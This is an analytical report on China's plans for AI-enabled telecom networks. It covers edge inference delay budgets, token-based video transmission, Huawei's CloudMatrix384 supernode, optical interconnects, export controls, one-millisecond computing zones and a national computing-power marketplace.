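| **Base station** | Estimate channels, choose beams, decode phones' reports | Radio processing runs in slots that often last half a millisecond |
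| **Router** | Tell a video call from a backup by the size and timing of packets; predict congestion | Packets pass too quickly to examine one by one |
| **Optical equipment** | Detect a weakening signal; adjust amplifiers | Serious failures are rare, so there is little training data |
| **Security gateway** | Flag traffic that resembles an attack, even when it is encrypted | False alarms can cut off legitimate customers |

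Packets pass through a router too quickly for a neural network of any size to process each one. On a link of 400 gigabits per second, a typical full-size packet of 1,500 bytes goes by in 30 nanoseconds. Ordinary forwarding chips would have to keep handling the packets while the AI analyzed samples and occasionally updated the forwarding rules. A modest processor may be enough for that, since few jobs inside a router need a model with as many as 7 billion parameters. An Intel representative told 环球网 in 2025 that a 32-core version of one of its network chips can perform 150 to 160 trillion operations per second, enough to run language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

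The expense could become serious at base stations. *A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* (Gemmi, Polese and Melodia, 2026) compares two kinds of server for radio processing, each able to handle six large cells (the areas that individual sets of antennas cover). A server with a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models, costs $45,000 and draws 1,200 watts. An ordinary server with a small accelerator for error correction costs $6,000 to $7,200 and draws 300 watts. Per cell, the GPU server costs $7,500 and draws 200 watts, compared with at most $1,200 and 50 watts for the ordinary server. For a million large cells, the GPU option would cost over $6 billion more and draw an extra 150 megawatts.

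The GPU does better with small cells. In a mix of three small cells to one large one, it handles about four times as much radio capacity as the ordinary server, so the two use almost the same power per unit of capacity. The GPU hardware still costs more than twice as much per unit.

Operators might recover the difference by renting out the GPUs when phone traffic is low. *AI-RAN on NPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia has shown 5G processing and a language model can run on one server at the same time, with part of the GPU reserved for each. In the model by Gemmi and colleagues, based on a dense urban network in Milan, rental income returns up to eight times the investment.

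That result comes from a simulation, and it depends on finding tenants. Someone chatting with a language model won't notice a saving of 10 milliseconds, so an operator would have to compete on price with large data centres that buy chips and electricity in bulk. Spare capacity also peaks at night, when fewer people use chatbots, and the study's usage curves show that the two kinds of demand complement each other only slightly. The ministry's choice of the cautious verb "explore" for this task therefore seems about right.

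Cheaper chips could make it more practical to build AI into radio equipment. *TensorPool* (2026) concludes that GPUs suit central equipment rooms but draw too much power for the remote units on masts. It proposes a specialised processor that performs 8.4 trillion operations per second on 4.3 watts. *AI-RAN on NPUs* explores running radio processing on neural processing units, which are built for AI inference, because the two tasks consist largely of similar arithmetic. This approach would suit China, where Huawei makes such chips, but it is less developed than the GPU systems.

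*Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) recommends testing each option in a complete cell site with the same antennas, traffic and AI workload, and reporting missed radio deadlines, the longest delays, power use and cost per cell. Comparing the options only on the speed of a single calculation would be misleading. Missed deadlines matter most when a customer's AI job shares the hardware, because a heavy job could slow down everyone's phone calls.

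### Edge inference and a drone's delay budget

Task 5 is about running models for customers. According to the text quoted by 第一财经, the ministry wants operators to explore putting inference computing into edge devices on mobile, optical, internet and industrial networks. It also wants research on dividing inference between the device, the edge and the cloud, to shorten delays and reduce the computing power that devices need.

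China Mobile's research institute describes a similar division in the white paper *面向5G-A与AI融合驱动的算网智一体化解决方案白皮书* (中移智库, 2025). Edge sites would handle urgent work, such as checking products on camera. Regional sites would train models on local data, and central sites would train the largest models and send finished versions to the edge. Those versions have to be small. Engineers can shrink a model by removing its less useful connections, training a smaller model to imitate it, or storing its numbers less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, but the 4-bit version is somewhat less accurate.

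A device can share the work with an edge site by handling easy cases itself and sending on the difficult ones. It can also run the first layers of a neural network and transmit the intermediate result, which may be smaller than the original picture and reveal less about the people in it.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the delay. Suppose a delivery drone is flying at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) when a cable comes into its camera's view. The table compares a small model on the drone with larger ones at an edge site 20 kilometres away and at a data centre 1,700 kilometres away, roughly the distance from Shanghai to Chengdu. The fibre times are calculated from the speed of light in glass, and the rest are plausible assumptions.

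| Step (milliseconds) | On the drone | Edge site | Distant data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the picture, and compress it if necessary | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Upload it by radio | – | 15 | 15 |
| Fibre, round trip | – | 0.2 | 17 |
| Routers and switches, round trip | – | 0.8 | 8 |
| Run the model | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Send the command back by radio | – | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **40** | **56** | **70** |
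| **Distance flown meanwhile** | **0.8 m** | **1.1 m** | **1.4 m** |

The upload time allows 5 milliseconds for waiting and 10 milliseconds for sending a 30-kilobyte picture at 24 megabits per second. In the panel discussion that 王 reported, a Huawei executive said each robot at a training ground needs that upload rate on average.

The edge site is only 14 milliseconds faster than the distant data centre, or 28 centimetres of flight. A short queue for the edge site's processor would cancel that advantage. A data centre 200 kilometres away could be faster than the edge site. With the faster chips, 2 milliseconds of fibre delay and 3 milliseconds of router delay, its total would be 50 milliseconds. The edge site is easier to justify where delays must be consistent, since its traffic crosses fewer shared links, or where a customer wants its data to stay on the premises.

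Real networks may be slower than the table assumes. In the table, the network part of the edge route takes 21 milliseconds round trip. At the second World Humanoid Robot Games in 2026, the network kept end-to-end latency below 30 milliseconds, according to 王, who does not specify whether that was one-way or round-trip. Robot makers are asking for less than 20 milliseconds.

A China Mobile factory pilot did somewhat better. At cable maker Hengtong's plant in Suzhou, the delay for signals from industrial controllers fell from 60 milliseconds to under 20, and variation in the delay fell by more than 80%. The white paper attributes this to a local 5G network that sent every packet twice and used whichever copy arrived first. The pilot therefore provides good evidence for edge networking but little about edge AI. The white paper notes that some industrial control needs delays below 1 millisecond,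 which the pilot did not approach.

### When the edge beats the device

An edge site is faster than the device if it saves more time on running the model than the network adds. In the drone example, the onboard model would have to take more than 46 milliseconds for the edge site to be faster. A small obstacle detector can run well within that limit and keeps working if the connection drops, so cable avoidance belongs on the drone. The organiser of the robot games similarly said that robots in a complicated contest could not depend on remote control.

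Tasks that need more computing power can run better at an edge site. If a model that identifies cracks in a bridge takes 300 milliseconds on a drone's small processor and 20 at the edge, running it at the edge gives a much faster result and uses less of the drone's battery. A shared edge processor may also be cheaper than a powerful chip in each of 50 factory cameras, provided the cameras don't all need it at once.

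An edge site is most useful when it has information the device lacks. A car's computer, however fast, can't detect a pedestrian hidden behind a bus, but a camera on the other side of the junction can. An edge site could combine the two views and send the car a warning. The car should use such warnings only to supplement its own sensors, because it will sometimes be out of coverage.

Moving work between chips and sites also requires common software. According to China Policy, Pan Helin, the economist on the MIIT expert committee, says the main bottlenecks include poor coordination between different types of processor and a lack of scheduling protocols. He expects the technology to spread first in highly automated factories. This is plausible because a factory has a fixed site, known equipment and one owner who can pay for the whole system.

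### Sending tokens instead of pictures

China Telecom is developing a system called AI Flow (智传网) to send much less data. It converts images, speech or video into tokens, the small units of data that AI models process, and the receiver uses a model to rebuild the content from them. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, one video stream used 3% of its original bandwidth and looked almost the same, Xinhua reported. Li Xuelong, who heads China Telecom's AI institute, suggested using the system for remote industrial inspection and emergency response.

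The significance of the 3% depends on what "original" means, which Xinhua's report doesn't define. Uncompressed high-definition video at 25 frames per second needs about 1.2 gigabits per second, and 3% of that is 37 megabits per second, more than ordinary compressed video needs. If the original was already a compressed stream of 5 megabits per second, AI Flow would need only 150 kilobits per second, which would be impressive. A fair test would compare the results of AI Flow and a modern video format at the same bandwidth, and include the time and electricity the models use at both ends.

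Quality is harder to judge than bandwidth. Ordinary compression tends to fail visibly, with blur or blocks, but a generative model can fill gaps with sharp, plausible details that were never there. It might smooth over a hairline crack, change a digit on a pressure gauge or give a distant person the wrong face. A viewer at a trade show would probably not notice such errors, but an inspector or a rescue team needs those details to be right.

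Testers should therefore measure whether people and software reach the same conclusions from the rebuilt video as from the original, especially when the scene contains something unusual. Operators could keep the original at the source for later checks, label the rebuilt video, and send important parts of the picture by ordinary means. As with the phone, AI Flow's sender and receiver need matching models, because a receiver with a different version could decode the tokens incorrectly.

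AI Flow resembles semantic communication, a wider line of research on sending the information a task needs instead of an exact copy. *Towards Native AI in 6G Standardization* (2025) applies this approach to the channel reports described above. A small error in one of these reports usually means a badly aimed beam and a slower download, and the next report can correct it. An invented detail in an inspection video could do more harm, for example by leading someone to approve a damaged bridge.

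### Longer-range research

Three other items in task 1 are less developed. **Network-native intelligence** means designing AI into the network from the start instead of adding separate functions later, with standard ways to collect data, share computing power and update models. No complete network of this kind exists. The 3GPP signalling for beams and positioning is a first step, and Korpi and colleagues suggest their paired models could be another.

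**Satellite-based computing** puts processors on linked satellites in orbit. A satellite could analyze its own pictures of a forest and send down the coordinates of a fire instead of hundreds of images. The Chinese company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched 12 satellites for computing in orbit in May 2025. A large network that moves jobs between satellites and ground stations would be much harder to build and run, because satellites have limited power, get rid of heat only by radiating it, and are difficult to repair.

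The **internet of agents** would extend agent communication beyond telecom operations to all kinds of agents with different owners. A traveller's agent might negotiate directly with those of an airline and a hotel. Existing protocols mostly connect services that people have chosen in advance. An open network would need the registry and identity checks in the five-year plan, as well as rules on payment and on liability when an agent agrees to something its owner didn't want.

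## Connecting AI chips, data centres and cities

The largest AI models will still train and run in big data centres, however much computing operators put at the edge. The computing-network technology initiative covers the links between chips inside those data centres. Task 7 covers transmission between data centres and across cities, and task 9 covers upload capacity and the lines that customers rent.

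### Why AI chips wait for one another

Training a large language model can take tens of thousands of chips, which have to keep exchanging results. *ChipLight* (2026), a study of chip design for training, identifies this traffic as the main limit on performance.

The amount of data the chips exchange depends on how engineers divide the work. They can give each chip a copy of the model and a different share of the training text, then combine the corrections (gradients) the copies calculate. They can also spread the model's layers over several chips, each passing its results to the next. Or they can split every layer into slices, which requires a rapid exchange within each layer. Many recent models contain "experts", parts that handle only some of the text, and engineers can put these on separate chips. Large training runs combine these methods. *An Information-Geometric Framework for OCS-Reconfigurable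 Interconnect Topology in Large-Scale AI Clusters* (2026) describes the resulting traffic as highly structured, except that the flow to experts keeps changing with the text.

If each chip holds a copy of a model with 8 billion parameters, the gradients take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. With a standard method of combining them, each chip sends about twice that, or 32 gigabytes, which takes 0.64 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. If the calculation takes one second, the chips spend 39% of their time waiting. A link eight times as fast would reduce the exchange to 0.08 seconds and the waiting to 7%. Software can start the exchange before the calculation ends, so real losses are often smaller, but this is harder when chips share a single layer and need each other's results immediately.

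More links also mean more faults. During 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3, switches and cables caused 35 of the 419 unexpected interruptions.

### Huawei's 384-chip supernode

In a conventional AI cluster, the chips in one server (often eight) have fast links to each other, and a slower network connects the servers. Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic within a server, which limits how they can divide a model. A supernode extends the fast links to hundreds of chips.

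*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Chinese example. CloudMatrix384 joins 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910 AI chips and 192 general-purpose processors through a network called Unified Bus that lets any chip exchange data directly with any other.

The team tested it with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts in most of its layers. On an eight-chip server, each chip would hold 32 experts per layer and run several of them in turn. Huawei's engineers spread the experts over 320 pieces of silicon, one on each, so that they could all work at once. Every token then has to travel to its experts and back at each of these layers, and on a slower network that traffic could cancel out the gain.

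Each chip processed 6,688 tokens of users' prompts per second. In a separate stage, it generated 1,943 tokens of answers per second while keeping the wait for each new token below 50 milliseconds. When the team lowered the limit to 15 milliseconds, output fell by 72% to 538 tokens per second, because a chip that has to answer faster can serve fewer users at a time.

The first two results beat figures for Nvidia's H100 and H800 when measured relative to each chip's theoretical computing power. This is good evidence that the links work well, but a slow chip can score highly on this measure, which excludes electricity use and cost. Huawei's engineers compared their results with other teams' published figures instead of running the systems side by side, and they tested inference but not training.

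### Replacing copper with light

Copper wire is cheap and reliable, but at these speeds the signal fades within a few metres, so it can only connect cards within a cabinet and perhaps to the one beside it. According to *腾讯四季度部署NPO超节点，光互连迎来商业化窗口* (张 and 郑, 2026), ByteDance's current copper design holds 64 AI cards per cabinet and can't grow beyond two cabinets. The next version uses optical links to connect 512 cards.

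Most optical links use a plug-in module at the front of the equipment. The electrical signal becomes distorted as it crosses the circuit board to the module, so the module usually contains a signal processor that cleans it up but uses power. Near-packaged optics converts the signal to light beside the chip, which makes the electrical path so short that engineers can leave out the signal processor.

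Co-packaged optics, which the ministry lists among the technologies to develop, puts the converter and the chip in the same package. It saves the most power and space, but it is hard to manufacture. One bad optical part can ruin an expensive package, and the buyer has to buy the chip and optics together.

Chinese companies mostly plan to start with the near-packaged version. Tencent intended to deploy a supernode of this kind in the last quarter of 2026. Alibaba launched one in September, and Huawei announced its Ascend 960 supernode, which can grow to 4,096 cards, the same month. According to Huawei figures repeated in the promotional article *卡位超节点关键环节，曦智科技SNPO硅光芯片首次亮相云栖大会* (杨, 2026), 5,500 optical units of 7.2 terabits per second replace 48,000 plug-in modules of 800 gigabits per second. The total capacities differ by about 3%, so the comparison is at least consistent.

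An executive at the chip designer Biren expects supernodes with near-packaged optics to arrive gradually in 2027 and at scale in 2028, the last year of the guidelines' work programme. 张 and 郑 write that the industry must first agree on standards and improve packaging, cooling and manufacturing yield. Some designs also need custom cabinets and specially adapted chips, which makes them slow and expensive to build.

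### Switching light without reading the data

An ordinary switch converts incoming light into an electrical signal, reads each packet's address, and turns the packet back into light to send it on. An all-optical switch redirects the light itself, for example with tiny mirrors. This avoids the power use and delay of two conversions, and the switch can often stay in place when the operator installs faster equipment at both ends.

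An all-optical switch can't read addresses, so it has to connect whole links, much as an old telephone exchange joined two lines. This suits training jobs in which the same chips exchange large amounts of data for hours. It works less well for traffic in mixture-of-experts models, where each token may need to go to a different destination. The ministry wants trials of networks that combine electrical and optical switches, so that the electrical ones could handle changeable traffic and the optical ones the large, steady flows.

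Faster optical switches would narrow the gap. At a trade fair in Shenzhen in September 2026, a Chinese company showed one that changes paths within nanoseconds, according to *直击光博会！芯片、光引擎、设备密集上新* (2026), a report by 上海证券报. The switch has only eight inputs and eight outputs, so a supernode with thousands of chips would need many of them in several layers, and each layer weakens the light.

### What Chinese suppliers can make

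The ministry refers to "research, development and verification", which fits an industry where much of this hardware is still at the sample stage. China Mobile similarly concluded in a 2025 white paper, which 张 and 郑 cite, that foreign companies had brought advanced optical links to mass production while Chinese companies were only starting to turn research into products. China is much stronger in plug-in modules, where Innolight is one of the world's largest suppliers.

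*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026), a survey of the links inside supernodes, lists a 25.6-terabit-per-second switch chip that a Chinese industry group announced in 2025. The American company Broadcom began shipping a chip with four times that capacity the same year.

| Hardware the ministry wants | What it does | Chinese progress |
|---|---|---|
| **High-speed optoelectronic chips** | Convert electrical signals to light and back | One supplier mass-produces supporting chips for 100 gigabits per wavelength; customers are testing its 200-gigabit samples |
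| **Forwarding and switching chips** | Read packet addresses and choose the output | 25.6 terabits per second, against 102.4 for the leading American chip |
| **All-optical switching devices** | Redirect light without converting it | Small nanosecond switch on show |
| **Co-packaged optics** | Put optical converters inside the chip's package | 6.4-terabit unit on show; near-packaged products are closer to wide use |
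| **Optical and electrical links for supernodes** | Join hundreds or thousands of AI chips | 384-chip system in production; 4,096-card system announced |

American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, affect this list in several ways. The original chip rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and link speed, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower links, including the H800. DeepSeek trained its models on H800s and worked hard to reduce the traffic between them. The United States dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, which brought the H800 under the controls, and has changed the rules several times since.

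The limits on manufacturing may matter more for the ministry's plans. A large switch chip needs an advanced production process to fit enough circuits into a small space without overheating. Chinese designers have restricted access to such processes abroad, and Chinese factories can't buy the best equipment for them. These limits affect optical chips less because older processes suit them well. Near-packaged optics also removes the need for the signal processor, which in the fastest modules comes mainly from American companies. 杨 cites limited access to advanced processes as one reason Chinese companies choose this approach.

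Good links can therefore make up for some of the weakness of individual chips, which helps explain why Chinese companies build such large supernodes. But if a company needs twice as many chips for the same work, it also has to buy more links, use more electricity and deal with more failures.

### Moving a petabyte between cities

The ministry wants the backbone to carry 400 and 800 gigabits per second on each wavelength of light. A fibre can carry many wavelengths at once, so 80 of them at 400 gigabits per second give a total of 32 terabits per second.

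An operator that moves from 400 to 800 gigabits needs half as many transmitters and receivers for the same traffic, which can lower the cost per bit. The fibre's total capacity doesn't necessarily double, because an 800-gigabit signal either occupies more of the spectrum or packs the data more tightly, which shortens the distance it can travel before noise corrupts it.

A company that wants to train a model in another province may first have to send a petabyte of data, or 8 million gigabits. Before overheads such as packet headers, that takes about 5.6 hours at 400 gigabits per second, 2.8 hours at 800 gigabits per second, and more than nine days at 10 gigabits per second. Distance adds little to these times, since an extra 2,000 kilometres of fibre delays the data by only 10 milliseconds one way.

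Few companies need such a link all the time. A 5.6-hour transfer uses less than 1% of a month, so renting the line for the whole month would be wasteful. The ministry therefore wants more trials of "task-based scheduling", in which a customer books capacity for a particular job. The text of the guidelines on 中国网 also lists lower bandwidth costs as an aim.

Chongqing has an early example of long-distance use. China Mobile's local company has connected the city to computing centres in Xinjiang, in the far north-west, partly to train driving systems for the carmaker Changan, according to *重庆市通信管理局组织开展城域“毫秒用算”专项行动调研* (2026), an account of an inspection by the city's communications administration. Training suits a link of this length because a delay of some tens of milliseconds makes little difference to a job that runs for days.

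### Why long links need to be "lossless"

When too much traffic arrives at a router, its memory fills up and it drops packets. This is usually harmless on the internet, because the sender detects the loss and sends them again. AI servers often use a faster method, remote direct memory access, which writes data straight into another computer's memory. Packet loss is a bigger problem for many versions of this method, because the sender has to resend the lost packet and everything it sent after it.

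Packet loss wastes more capacity over longer distances. On a 2,000-kilometre route, the sender takes about 20 milliseconds to learn of a loss, and at 400 gigabits per second it has sent another gigabyte by then. If each packet is 4,000 bytes, the sender must resend 250,000 of them. If the network lost one packet in 100,000, the link would deliver less than a third of its capacity. Inside a data centre with a round trip of 10 microseconds, the same loss rate would waste about 0.1% of capacity.

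A lossless network signals the sender to pause before any memory fills up. Over 2,000 kilometres, the signal takes 10 milliseconds to arrive, and data already in the fibre keeps coming for another 10. To hold the data that arrives in that time, the receiving equipment needs a gigabyte of spare memory for every 400-gigabit link. Engineers can also use protocols that resend only the missing packets, or reserve capacity before a transfer starts. MIIT's 2025 plan for linking computing centres, the *算力互联互通行动计划*, set 2026 as the date for promoting new high-performance transport protocols. The guidelines call for more trials and practical use of wide-area lossless networks.

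Training one model in several cities at once would demand more of the network than moving files. The gradients of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, and sending them once over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes 40 seconds, much longer than a training step usually takes. The sites would need dozens of such links or a training method that exchanges results less often. Lossless transmission alone would therefore not make distant data centres work like one supernode.

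### What counts as one millisecond

One-millisecond computing zones should reach 75% coverage by 2028. The ministry's explanation doesn't specify how to measure this coverage, but an earlier MIIT campaign gives a good indication.

In October 2025 the ministry announced a campaign on "millisecond computing" in cities. *Launching a special action for "millisecond computing" in urban areas* lists its three latency limits: under 1 millisecond between computing centres, under 1 millisecond from key locations to computing resources, and under 10 milliseconds from users' devices to applications. Lin (2025) reports in *Superfast Computing Planned for Urban AI* that the limit between centres applies to one-way delay in the optical layer. The campaign also called for at least 70% of urban areas to have a latency of 1 millisecond between access points and computing centres, as part of a network due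 in 2027.

The new target seems to extend the old one, with a figure five percentage points higher and a deadline one year later. If so, it measures the delay from an operator's access point to a computing centre, and the 75% refers to urban areas, as China Policy also reads it. Lin does not specify whether the access limit is one-way, but officials seem to treat it that way. In Chongqing, the communications administration described a link from a laboratory to a computing centre as a success because its one-way delay stayed within 1 millisecond.

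The difference matters because it affects how far the computing centre can be from the access point. At the speed of light in fibre, ignoring equipment delays, a one-way limit allows up to 200 kilometres, while a round-trip limit allows less than 100. Since area grows with the square of distance, a one-way zone can cover about four times as much land.

Jiangsu's claims fit the reading that the latency limits are one-way. In *看1ms城市算网如何实现“毫秒用算”*, an official at the province's communications administration told 吴 (2026) that Jiangsu had largely achieved 1 millisecond within cities and 3 milliseconds within the province. Xuzhou and Suzhou, at opposite ends of Jiangsu, are about 450 kilometres apart in a straight line. Light in optical fibre needs at least 2.25 milliseconds to travel that distance one way and 4.5 milliseconds for the round trip, so a 3-millisecond limit between the two cities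 is possible only one-way.

Some city links already meet even the stricter round-trip limit. The American data centre company Equinix publishes round-trip times for its city links in *AMER 地区地铁连接*. Between two of its Atlanta sites, data takes 0.396 milliseconds by the short route and 1.167 by the long one. Both routes would meet a one-way limit of 1 millisecond, but the long one would exceed a round-trip limit of 1 millisecond. A fair test in China should therefore include backup routes, because traffic has to use them when the main cable breaks.

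Within most cities, intermediate equipment adds more delay than distance does. Each time a device converts light into an electrical signal, queues the data and converts it back, it adds delay. The 2025 campaign called for at least half of key network nodes to have all-optical cross-connects by 2027. These pass whole wavelengths from one fibre to another. Huawei, which sells optical transport equipment, says China Mobile's Zhejiang company moved such equipment to rooms nearer its customers.

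It is less clear whether coverage is measured by area or by population. The 2025 campaign refers to urban areas, but 环球网 describes Hangzhou's progress in terms of a zone covering 20 million people. The city has only about 12.6 million residents, so the figure presumably includes neighbouring places. If 80% of a city's people live on 30% of its land, a network covering only that land would pass the 75% test by population but fail it by area. The ministry could settle this by publishing one formula, a starting figure and a list of the points it measures.

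The leading provinces may already be close to the national target. 环球网 describes the zones as largely complete in the Zhejiang cities that have computing centres, which leaves out the province's other cities. *杭州打造6G第一城、城市网络延时低至1毫秒* (诸, 2026) reports that Zhejiang's new five-year plan aims for network latency of 1 millisecond within cities, 3 within the province and 5 across the Yangtze delta. The national target will test poorer provinces more, where computing centres are farther apart.

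### Who benefits from a one-millisecond link

The measured delay ends at the operator's access point, so it excludes the radio link to a phone and the time a model takes to answer. In the Huawei tests, each new token took up to 50 milliseconds, so a 500-token answer would take up to 25 seconds. Cutting the network's one-way delay from 5 milliseconds to 1 would save the user a total of 8 milliseconds over the round trip.

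Short delays matter more between machines. Two data centres in the same city can keep identical copies of a bank's records, with each transaction completed only after both confirm it. If a job needs 1,000 such confirmations one after another, a round trip of 2 milliseconds adds 2 seconds, and one of 20 milliseconds adds 20 seconds. Nearby centres can also share storage or take over each other's work.

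One of 吴's examples is less convincing. The Suzhou company Jiushi (九识) runs more than 30,000 driverless delivery vehicles in over 300 cities, and a manager said that intervening remotely in an emergency requires delays of only milliseconds. But the vehicles' data has to cross a mobile network first, and the delay between Suzhou and most of those cities is far more than one millisecond. The local link probably helps more with the company's other work in Suzhou, such as training models and storing data.

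Task 9 would give customers a choice of leased lines. In the text quoted by 证券时报, the ministry lists three types:

- **Optical transport network (OTN) lines** reserve a fixed channel for one customer, which keeps delays steady and the traffic separate from everyone else's. 中国信息通信研究院's *光传送网（OTN）专线洞察报告* (2023), a study of seven sectors by a government research institute, found demand for these qualities among banks, hospitals and public bodies.
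- **Passive optical network lines** share fibre among nearby customers, as home broadband does. They are usually cheaper and may be enough for a small firm.
- **Internet Protocol (IP) lines** send packets through routers. They are easy to connect to many places, but delays vary more when the network is busy.

The ministry wants operators to set these lines up quickly and adjust them as needs change. For a firm that rents AI chips for a week, quick setup could matter more than cutting the delay by a fraction of a millisecond, since a line that takes a month to install would be ready too late.

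### Can the west serve the east in real time?

Pan Helin, the economist on the MIIT expert committee, argues that the upgrades could let applications in eastern China use computing resources in the west in real time, China Policy reports. This would help East Data, West Computing, the national programme to serve eastern demand from western data centres. Whether this is possible depends on how much delay counts as "real time".

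The 17-millisecond round trip between Shanghai and Chengdu assumes a straight fibre, but real cables bend around mountains and pass through equipment, which adds delay. MIIT's 2023 *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set a limit of 1.5 times the theoretical delay for links between hub clusters by 2025. Applied to straight-line distances, that limit allows a round trip of about 26 milliseconds between Shanghai and Chengdu, and about 50 between Shanghai and Urumqi, which are about 3,300 kilometres apart. Straighter routes can save a few milliseconds. Upgrading backbones from 400 to 800 gigabits per second can reduce queues but does not change the speed of light in the fibre.

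The table applies the 26 milliseconds to several kinds of work. The tolerances are approximate.

| Work | Delay it tolerates | Chengdu data centre, Shanghai user |
|---|---|---|
| **Training, overnight data analysis** | Minutes or more | Suitable |
| **Chatbot** | A few hundred milliseconds before the answer starts | Suitable; the delay occurs once, not for every token |
| **Spoken conversation with an AI** | About 150 milliseconds one-way on the network | Suitable if the model itself is fast |
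| **Agent making 50 requests in a row** | Usually a few seconds | Adds 1.3 seconds; acceptable for most office tasks |
| **Fast online games** | A few tens of milliseconds, round trip | Borderline once image processing is included |
| **Close remote control of a robot** | Robot makers ask for under 20 milliseconds | Unsuitable if the limit covers the round trip |
| **Some industrial control** | Under 1 millisecond | Impossible |

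Pan's claim therefore holds for most current uses of language models, though many of these were technically possible before the upgrades. The claim fails for machines that must react within a few milliseconds, whatever equipment the operators install. Pan expects high-value uses to stay in the east while the west supplies energy and land. A chatbot company choosing between the two regions will probably care more about the price of computing and the cost of moving data than about 26 milliseconds.

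### More capacity for uploads

Task 9 also covers the upload capacity that AI agents and robots need. In the panel discussion that 王 reported, Huawei vice-president Fang Xiang said uploads have grown 1.5 to 2 times as fast as downloads over the past two years. According to Fang, each connection at robot training grounds needs 24 megabits per second on average and uploads 30 gigabytes a day, and visitors who point a phone at the exhibits in a Shanghai museum for an AI explanation use about 20 megabits per second. Fang expects upload traffic to grow 13-fold by 2030.

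The two robot figures are compatible if a robot sends data for just under three hours a day, because sending 30 gigabytes at 24 megabits per second takes 10,000 seconds. The forecast is much bolder, since traffic would have to grow by about 90% a year for four years if it starts from 2026. Huawei sells the equipment operators would need, and Fang also urged them to build somewhat ahead of demand. A training ground is also a poor guide to how much data a finished robot will send, because robots there record everything so that engineers can teach them.

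Better uploads are needed even if the forecast is too high, because mobile networks handle uploads less well than downloads. A phone transmits with about a fifth of a watt, while a large base station can use hundreds of watts, so upload speeds drop sharply far from the station. Uploads and downloads also alternate on China's main 5G frequencies, and operators allot most of the time to downloads.

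An operator that gives uploads a larger share of network capacity leaves less for people watching video. It can avoid this by adding a separate frequency band for uploads, preferably a low one that carries farther, though low bands are narrow and already busy. If a cell can receive 400 megabits per second, it can serve 16 robots at 24 megabits each, but only two at the 200 megabits that some robot makers want. A warehouse with 50 such robots would need many small cells or much more processing on the robots.

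## Pooling computing power across the country

Customers benefit from fast links only if they can find available chips at the other end, run their software on them and pay the chips' owner. Task 8 covers where data centres should go and how platforms should connect them. Task 6 and the computing services initiative cover the cloud services that operators sell from those data centres.

### Hubs, regional centres and edge sites

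The ministry's explanation describes a system with three tiers: hub, region and edge. The hubs come from the East Data, West Computing programme, which the government launched in 2022. Four of the eight hubs serve areas with heavy demand, around Beijing, Shanghai, the Pearl River delta and Chengdu–Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, remote areas where energy and land are cheaper. The national five-year plan calls for taking the programme further and building a computing system with several tiers, according to *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026).

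The government research institute CAICT describes which AI work suits which size of computing centre in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025). Training a large foundation model takes a high-end cluster of about 10,000 chips with EFLOPS-scale capacity. A centre with hundreds of PFLOPS (thousandths of an EFLOPS) is enough to run finished models, or to train and fine-tune models with up to tens of billions of parameters. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a customer's own data.

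| Tier | Typical site | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|
| **Hub** | Clusters of 10,000 chips or more | Training the largest models; large jobs that can wait |
| **Region** | A centre for one city or province, with hundreds of PFLOPS | Fine-tuning; training smaller models; most chatbots and office software |
| **Edge** | A few chips in an equipment room or factory | Camera inspection and other work that needs a fast, steady response |

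Guangzhou's draft measures on computing infrastructure, *广州市推进算力基础设施高质量发展的若干措施* (2025), show how a city might apply this. Guangzhou would have five main computing areas, with the hub's large cluster in Shaoguan, farther north. It would reserve other local sites for work that needs a response within 10 milliseconds and has to be in the city. The restriction is sensible because small sites cost more to run per chip and are harder to keep busy.

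### One job, from request to bill

MIIT set out the design for the pool in its 2025 Computing Interconnection Action Plan. A later construction plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, adds the working details. There is one national platform, with regional and industry platforms below it.

A data centre that wants to sell capacity first registers with a regional platform and receives a code that records its chips' owner, location, type and performance. The national platform files the code so that buyers elsewhere can use it to find the chips.

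Suppose a lift manufacturer in Shanghai wants to fine-tune a model on 2 terabytes of maintenance records and needs 64 chips for three days. It enters these requirements on a platform, perhaps with a price limit. Hubei's platform also lets users prioritise cost, speed, security, network delay or green electricity, according to CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026).

The platform searches the identifiers for suitable chips, checks each site's systems for available ones, and compares the network routes. It might find 64 chips in Shanghai and a cheaper set in Ningxia. If the company chooses Ningxia, sending its records there takes 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The software travels in a container, which holds the program and the code it depends on.

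While the job runs, the site should save the partly trained model regularly. If it does this every hour and a chip fails on the third day, the company loses at most an hour's work.

The Action Plan encourages billing by the card-hour, which is one chip used for one hour. This job uses 4,608 card-hours. The Chinese cloud company DataCanvas (九章云极) charges 18 yuan for an hour of computing at 312 trillion calculations per second, its chairman Fang Lei told China Securities Journal (2026), in *算力网建设序幕拉开*. If the job's 64 chips each ran at that speed without a break, the bill would be about 83,000 yuan. DataCanvas charges for the calculations a customer uses, so the bill would be half as much if the chips were busy half the time, while card-hour billing would still charge the full amount.

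### How much of the pool exists

The Action Plan calls for a fairly complete set of standards, identifiers and rules by the end of 2026. By then, the platforms should be working, and the leading computing companies should have connected the capacity they offer to the public. By 2028, standard connections should cover most such capacity nationwide, and users should be able to find and obtain it on demand.

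The national platform is already running, but in 2026 Shanghai's economy commission and communications administration were still inviting companies to build the industry platforms. According to CAICT's April report, the national platform had brought together more than 100 EFLOPS of computing power through identifiers. This is about 5% of the national total for March, assuming both figures use the same numerical precision.

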